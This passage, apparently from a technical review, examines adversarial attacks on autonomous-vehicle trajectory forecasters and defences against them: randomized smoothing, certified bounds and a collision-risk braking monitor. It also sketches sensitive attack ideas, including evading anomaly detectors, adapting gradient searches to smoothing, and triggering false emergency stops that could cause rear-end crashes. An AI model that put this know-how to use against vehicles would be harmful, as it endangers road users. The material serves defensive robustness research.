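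Attackers can also adapt to anomaly detectors. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) argues that these detectors can easily spot earlier attacks because their paths differ so much from human driving, and it proposes stealthier ones. An attacker with a copy of the detector could add its anomaly score to the attack's loss function and search for a path that misleads the forecaster without raising an alarm. Even when an alarm is correct, the AV still has to predict where the suspicious car will go.

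### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the history many times, runs the forecaster on every copy, and combines the results. With averaging, the smoothed forecaster is

$$g(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(X + \varepsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where f is the original forecaster and σ sets the amount of noise.

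Averaging does not protect the constant-velocity forecaster. Its forecast is a weighted sum of positions, so the noise cancels out and the attack's full effect remains. Smoothing helps only where a forecast changes abruptly. Suppose a forecaster predicts a lane change of 3.5 m whenever a car is more than 0.3 m to the left of its lane's centre, and no movement otherwise. If an attacker shifts a car from 0.2 m to 0.35 m, the forecast jumps by 3.5 m. With noise of σ = 0.25 m, 34% of the noisy copies exceed the threshold before the attack and 58% after it, so the average forecast moves only from 1.2 m to 2.0 m. However, smoothing also makes the forecast for the unattacked car wrong by 1.2 m.

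This example also shows that averaging different manoeuvres can produce a forecast that a car is unlikely to follow. If the car will either stay in its lane or change lanes, the average may end between the lanes.

In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested noise on positions and on control inputs such as acceleration. Independent noise on positions produces impossible driving. With σ = 0.25 m and positions a tenth of a second apart, the typical false acceleration is about 61 m/s². Noise on the controls produces smoother paths, but its effect on position accumulates over time. To make the two comparable, Schumann and colleagues set the acceleration noise for a history of H steps to

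$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2}$$

With twelve steps, this gives about 1.0 m/s², which is within the range of ordinary driving.

They used 20 noisy copies per forecast and the attack that constrains both the past and the future. On rounD, they also trained some forecasters on noisy histories. These are the results for σ = 0.25 m, with each cell giving the ADE in metres without an attack, at a 0.25 m limit and at a 1 m limit:

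| Dataset and forecaster | No smoothing | Positions, in use only | Controls, in use only | Controls, in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounD, Trajectron++ | 0.12 / 4.99 / 6.34 | 0.34 / 1.41 / 2.71 | 0.53 / 2.82 / 4.88 | 0.38 / 0.49 / 1.10 |
| rounD, ADAPT | 0.54 / 0.66 / 0.75 | 1.50 / 1.58 / 1.64 | 0.49 / 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.69 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | 0.47 / 0.66 / 2.06 | 0.47 / 0.64 / 2.02 | 0.64 / 0.75 / 2.56 | – |
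| L-GAP, ADAPT | 1.17 / 1.87 / 2.95 | 1.42 / 1.62 / 2.72 | 1.16 / 1.51 / 1.43 | – |

The best result is for Trajectron++ on rounD, with control noise added in both training and use. At the 0.25 m limit, this cut the error under attack by 90%, from 4.989 m to 0.487 m, but raised the error without an attack from 0.116 m to 0.376 m. Most of the benefit seems to come from training, because adding the same noise only in use left an error of 2.82 m under attack. A forecaster trained on noisy controls but used without smoothing might do nearly as well, and would need only one run per forecast.

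The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On L-GAP, position smoothing reduced the error of Trajectron++ by only 4% at the same limit, and control smoothing increased it. ADAPT did best with control smoothing on both datasets. Position smoothing more than doubled its error on rounD, with or without an attack.

Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness. For each forecaster, at least one setting did help against every attack they tried, but other settings did serious harm. When smoothing with σ = 1 m was applied to the controls only during use, the error of Trajectron++ on rounD rose to 10.6 m at the 0.25 m limit, twice the undefended error. A developer would have to choose the setting separately for each forecaster, using realistic attacks.

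### Whether the attacks allowed for the smoothing

An attacker who knows about the smoothing would search for a history that misleads the average forecast. The usual method is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the history. With 20 copies, a 100-step search would need about 2,000 forecaster runs, which is feasible for an attacker who has the model.

Schumann and colleagues describe their attack as white-box, but they don't say whether the search included the smoothing. Their results suggest that it didn't. On L-GAP, ADAPT with control smoothing had an error of 1.51 m at the 0.25 m limit and 1.43 m at the 1 m limit. An attacker with the larger limit can use any perturbation that the smaller one permits, so a search aimed at the smoothed forecaster should produce at least as large an error. On rounD, with σ = 1 m in training and use, the attack reduced the error of Trajectron++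 from 0.92 m to 0.89 m.

Gradient searches sometimes fail, so these patterns aren't proof. But if the attacks did target the forecaster without smoothing, the 90% reduction measures how well smoothing works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The reduction could be much smaller against an attacker who knows.

### From measured robustness to a guarantee

Every result so far is for measured robustness, which is the error under the attacks that someone tried. A guarantee covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including those no search has found.

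Randomized smoothing can provide a guarantee because the noise has a known distribution. Suppose the forecast from each noisy copy of a history either passes or fails a test, such as having an ADE below 2 m, and let p be the share of copies that pass. An attack shifts all the copies by δ. We don't know which histories pass, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the worst case, in which a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the histories that pass from those that fail.

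Only the noise in the direction of δ then matters, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves a passing share of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays at or above one half as long as

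$$\lVert \delta \rVert \le R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Suppose σ is 0.4 m and 97.7% of the copies pass. Since Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2.0, the guaranteed radius R is 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8 m. An attack of 0.4 m leaves at least 84% of the copies passing, and an attack of 0.8 m leaves at least half. If only 60% had passed before the attack, R would be 0.1 m.

More noise increases the radius only if enough forecasts still pass. Doubling σ to 0.8 m would double R if p stayed the same, but if p fell to 84%, R would stay at 0.8 m.

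### Bounds on where the forecast can go

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, the 2024 preprint by Bahari and colleagues, uses the same property of the noise to bound each coordinate of a pedestrian's forecast. The smoothed forecast is the median of the noisy ones. For any attack of size up to R, it stays between two percentiles of the forecasts from the unaltered history:

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X) \;\le\; g(X + \delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

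With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the forecast sideways positions. If these lie 0.4 m to the left and 0.5 m to the right of the median, no attack within radius R can push the smoothed forecast outside that range.

The bound doesn't use the true future, so an AV could calculate it while driving. For forecasters with a single output, 100 noisy copies took less than 0.1 s on one graphics card. The experiments kept R at 0.1 m for the whole history, and produced these averages:

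| Smoothed forecaster | FDE | Worst FDE within the bound | Collision rate | Collision rate counting the whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing itself reduced accuracy only slightly, since the original forecasters had an FDE of 1.12 to 1.14 m. The last column gives the share of cases in which a neighbour was within the bound. This is an upper limit on the share with a predicted collision, and actual attacks might cause far fewer. But in about half of the cases, the guarantee can't rule out a predicted collision.

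Filtering the noisy histories before the forecast tightened the bounds. At a fixed FDE of 1.2 m, a Wiener filter, a standard way to remove noise from a signal, reduced EqMotion's average final half-width from 1.20 m to 0.78 m. In the 2025 conference version, Bahari and colleagues add a diffusion-based filter for the same purpose. Protecting against changes to everyone's history instead of one person's widened the bound from 0.99 m to 1.21 m.

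The proof assumes exact percentiles, but the published code estimates them from 100 random copies. The copy at the 69th percentile of that sample could plausibly be anywhere from the 60th to the 78th percentile of the true distribution. A strict guarantee would need a safety margin for this sampling error, which would widen the bounds.

Conformal prediction, another statistical method, draws a region that contains the true future path a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. This share is an average over data similar to the calibration data, so any single forecast can still be wrong. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Neural Network Models* (He, 2024) presents an attack that misleads a forecaster using conformal prediction while satisfying the method's assumptions, and reports severe consequences in simulation.

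### Guarantees that the error stays below a threshold

In *TrajRS* (June 2026), Zhang and colleagues test whether a pedestrian forecast stays close enough to the true future. They set a safety threshold s for the ADE, count the noisy copies whose forecasts fall within it, and calculate R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a cautious lower estimate of the share that pass. Because this estimate allows for the limited number of copies, the guarantee can be wrong only with a small, known probability.

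One version certifies the best of 20 futures, and a stricter one considers all possible futures. In practice, the stricter version counts a noisy copy as safe if at least 99% of its futures are within the threshold. For one pedestrian in the crowd recordings, with σ = 0.3 m, it gave these radii:

| Smoothed forecaster | ADE below 2 m | Below 3 m | Below 4 m | Below 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
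| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

At this noise level, the test can certify only about 0.74 m even if all 1,000 copies are safe, so the repeated value of 0.73 m reflects the number of copies more than the forecasters. AgentFormer and MemoNet get no guarantee at 2 m, perhaps because they produce more varied futures. A forecaster that rightly considers both crossing and waiting will always predict some futures far from what happened.

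At the edge of the radius, the theorem also guarantees only that half of the noisy copies remain safe. It doesn't prove that the smoothed forecaster's output, a representative path chosen from all the copies' futures, stays within the threshold under attack.

Smoothing appeared to reduce accuracy only slightly. With noise of 1 m, the best-of-20 ADE fell from 0.29 m to 0.26 m for Trajectron++, though it rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m for MemoNet. Trajectron++ probably improved because the method chooses 20 representative paths from 200,000 (20 futures for each of 10,000 copies), and these cover the possibilities more evenly than 20 random paths would.

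An AV couldn't calculate this guarantee while driving, because the test compares each forecast with what actually happened next. *TrajRS* is therefore a way to audit a forecaster on recorded data. A good result suggests the forecaster would do well in similar scenes, but it doesn't certify the next forecast.

### How much each position may move

Both guarantees limit the size of the change to the whole history, whereas most attacks limit the change to each position. If positions 1 to n move by $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the total size is

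$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_n^2}$$

If they all move by the same distance a, this is a√n. A radius of 0.1 m therefore allows nine positions to move by 3.3 cm each, or a single position to move by the full 10 cm. For even shifts, the guarantees and some of the attacks compare as follows:

| Guarantee or attack | Positions | Shift per position | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
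| Guarantee of Bahari and colleagues | 9 | 3.3 cm | 0.10 m |
| *TrajRS*, Trajectron++ in the scene above | 8 | 26 cm | 0.73 m |
| S-ATTack on D-Pool, average shift | 9 | 4.2 cm | 0.13 m |
| S-ATTack, limit | 9 | 20 cm | 0.60 m |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022), cars in nuScenes, limit | 4 | 100 cm | 2.0 m |

Bahari and colleagues' guarantee does not cover even the average perturbation S-ATTack uses against D-Pool. The *TrajRS* radius would cover the attack's 20 cm limit, but it guarantees only that half of the noisy copies keep an average displacement error below 2 m.

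The *TrajRS* guarantee covers even smaller changes per person if several people's histories change. The paper's definition of robustness lets every pedestrian's history change by the full radius, but its theorem limits the combined size of all the changes. With five people and equal changes, a radius of 0.73 m allows 0.33 m per person, or 12 cm per position.

Both papers certify pedestrian forecasts. Attacks on cars commonly use a 1 m limit, which is far larger than the certified radii, and adding enough noise to cover it could hide whether a car is staying in its lane or leaving it.

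### Braking when a collision looks likely

A collision-risk monitor checks the planner's output instead of its input. RiskMonitor, from *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is a small network that does this without changing the planner. It uses the planner's internal representations of the plan and of other road users to estimate the probability that the plan will bring the AV within 1 m of someone. One version, RiskMonitor-G, also uses the distances between the plan and the forecasts.

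Xiong and colleagues attached the monitor to UniAD, an end-to-end planner from 2023, in the NeuroNCAP simulator. At the first step where the risk passed a threshold, the AV braked to a standstill. They also tried a simple rule that brakes when the plan overlaps with the planner's own most likely forecasts. These are the collision rates over 1,000 runs with each set-up:

| Other vehicle | No monitor | Simple rule | RiskMonitor, internal representations only | RiskMonitor-G |
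|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The simple rule achieved about three quarters of the improvement, so UniAD had often forecast the conflict but failed to avoid it. This fits Seyam and colleagues' finding that planners usually detect the vehicles they hit.

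Every scenario in this test is dangerous, so the collision rates don't measure how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily. Xiong and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on recorded nuScenes drives with four planners. At one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G caught only 34 to 54% of the episodes in which a plan came too close to someone. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 71 to 84%. Passengers wouldn't accept a full stop that often, and the paper presents the braking as a proof of concept.

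The monitor also depends on what the planner has detected. At a threshold that flagged 10% of safe plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of UniAD's collisions with objects it had detected but only 18% of its collisions with objects it had missed. An attack that hides a pedestrian from the detector would therefore probably hide the danger from the monitor too.

Nobody has tested RiskMonitor under attack. It might work well against DERAIL, which pushes the plan towards danger without aiming to change the forecasts of other road users. But the altered image could still corrupt those forecasts, and an attacker with a copy of the monitor could include its score in the search.

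An attacker could also exploit the braking itself. The false lane change of 2022 produced a forecast that crossed the AV's path, which is the condition that triggers the simple rule. RiskMonitor-G uses the same forecasts, so it would probably react too. The planner might have ignored the false forecast or slowed down gently, but the monitor brings the AV to a full stop. In the simulator, a single false alarm kept the brake on until the end of the run.

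The simulated AV brakes at up to 6 m/s² and eases off at low speed, so it needs about 20 m to stop from 15 m/s. The following driver in the earlier braking example needs almost 34 m, so they would hit the AV if they were less than about 14 m behind it, and the attacker would not have to be involved in the crash.

Releasing the brake once the risk falls would limit the harm from a brief false alarm. Braking less hard when the monitor is less certain, which Xiong and colleagues suggest for future work, would also limit it. The AV could also wait for a second alarm or for confirmation from a separate radar, but this would delay braking, and at 15 m/s the AV travels 7.5 m in half a second. In the oncoming scenarios, the collision rate with RiskMonitor-G was still 55.6% even though the AV braked at the first alarm.
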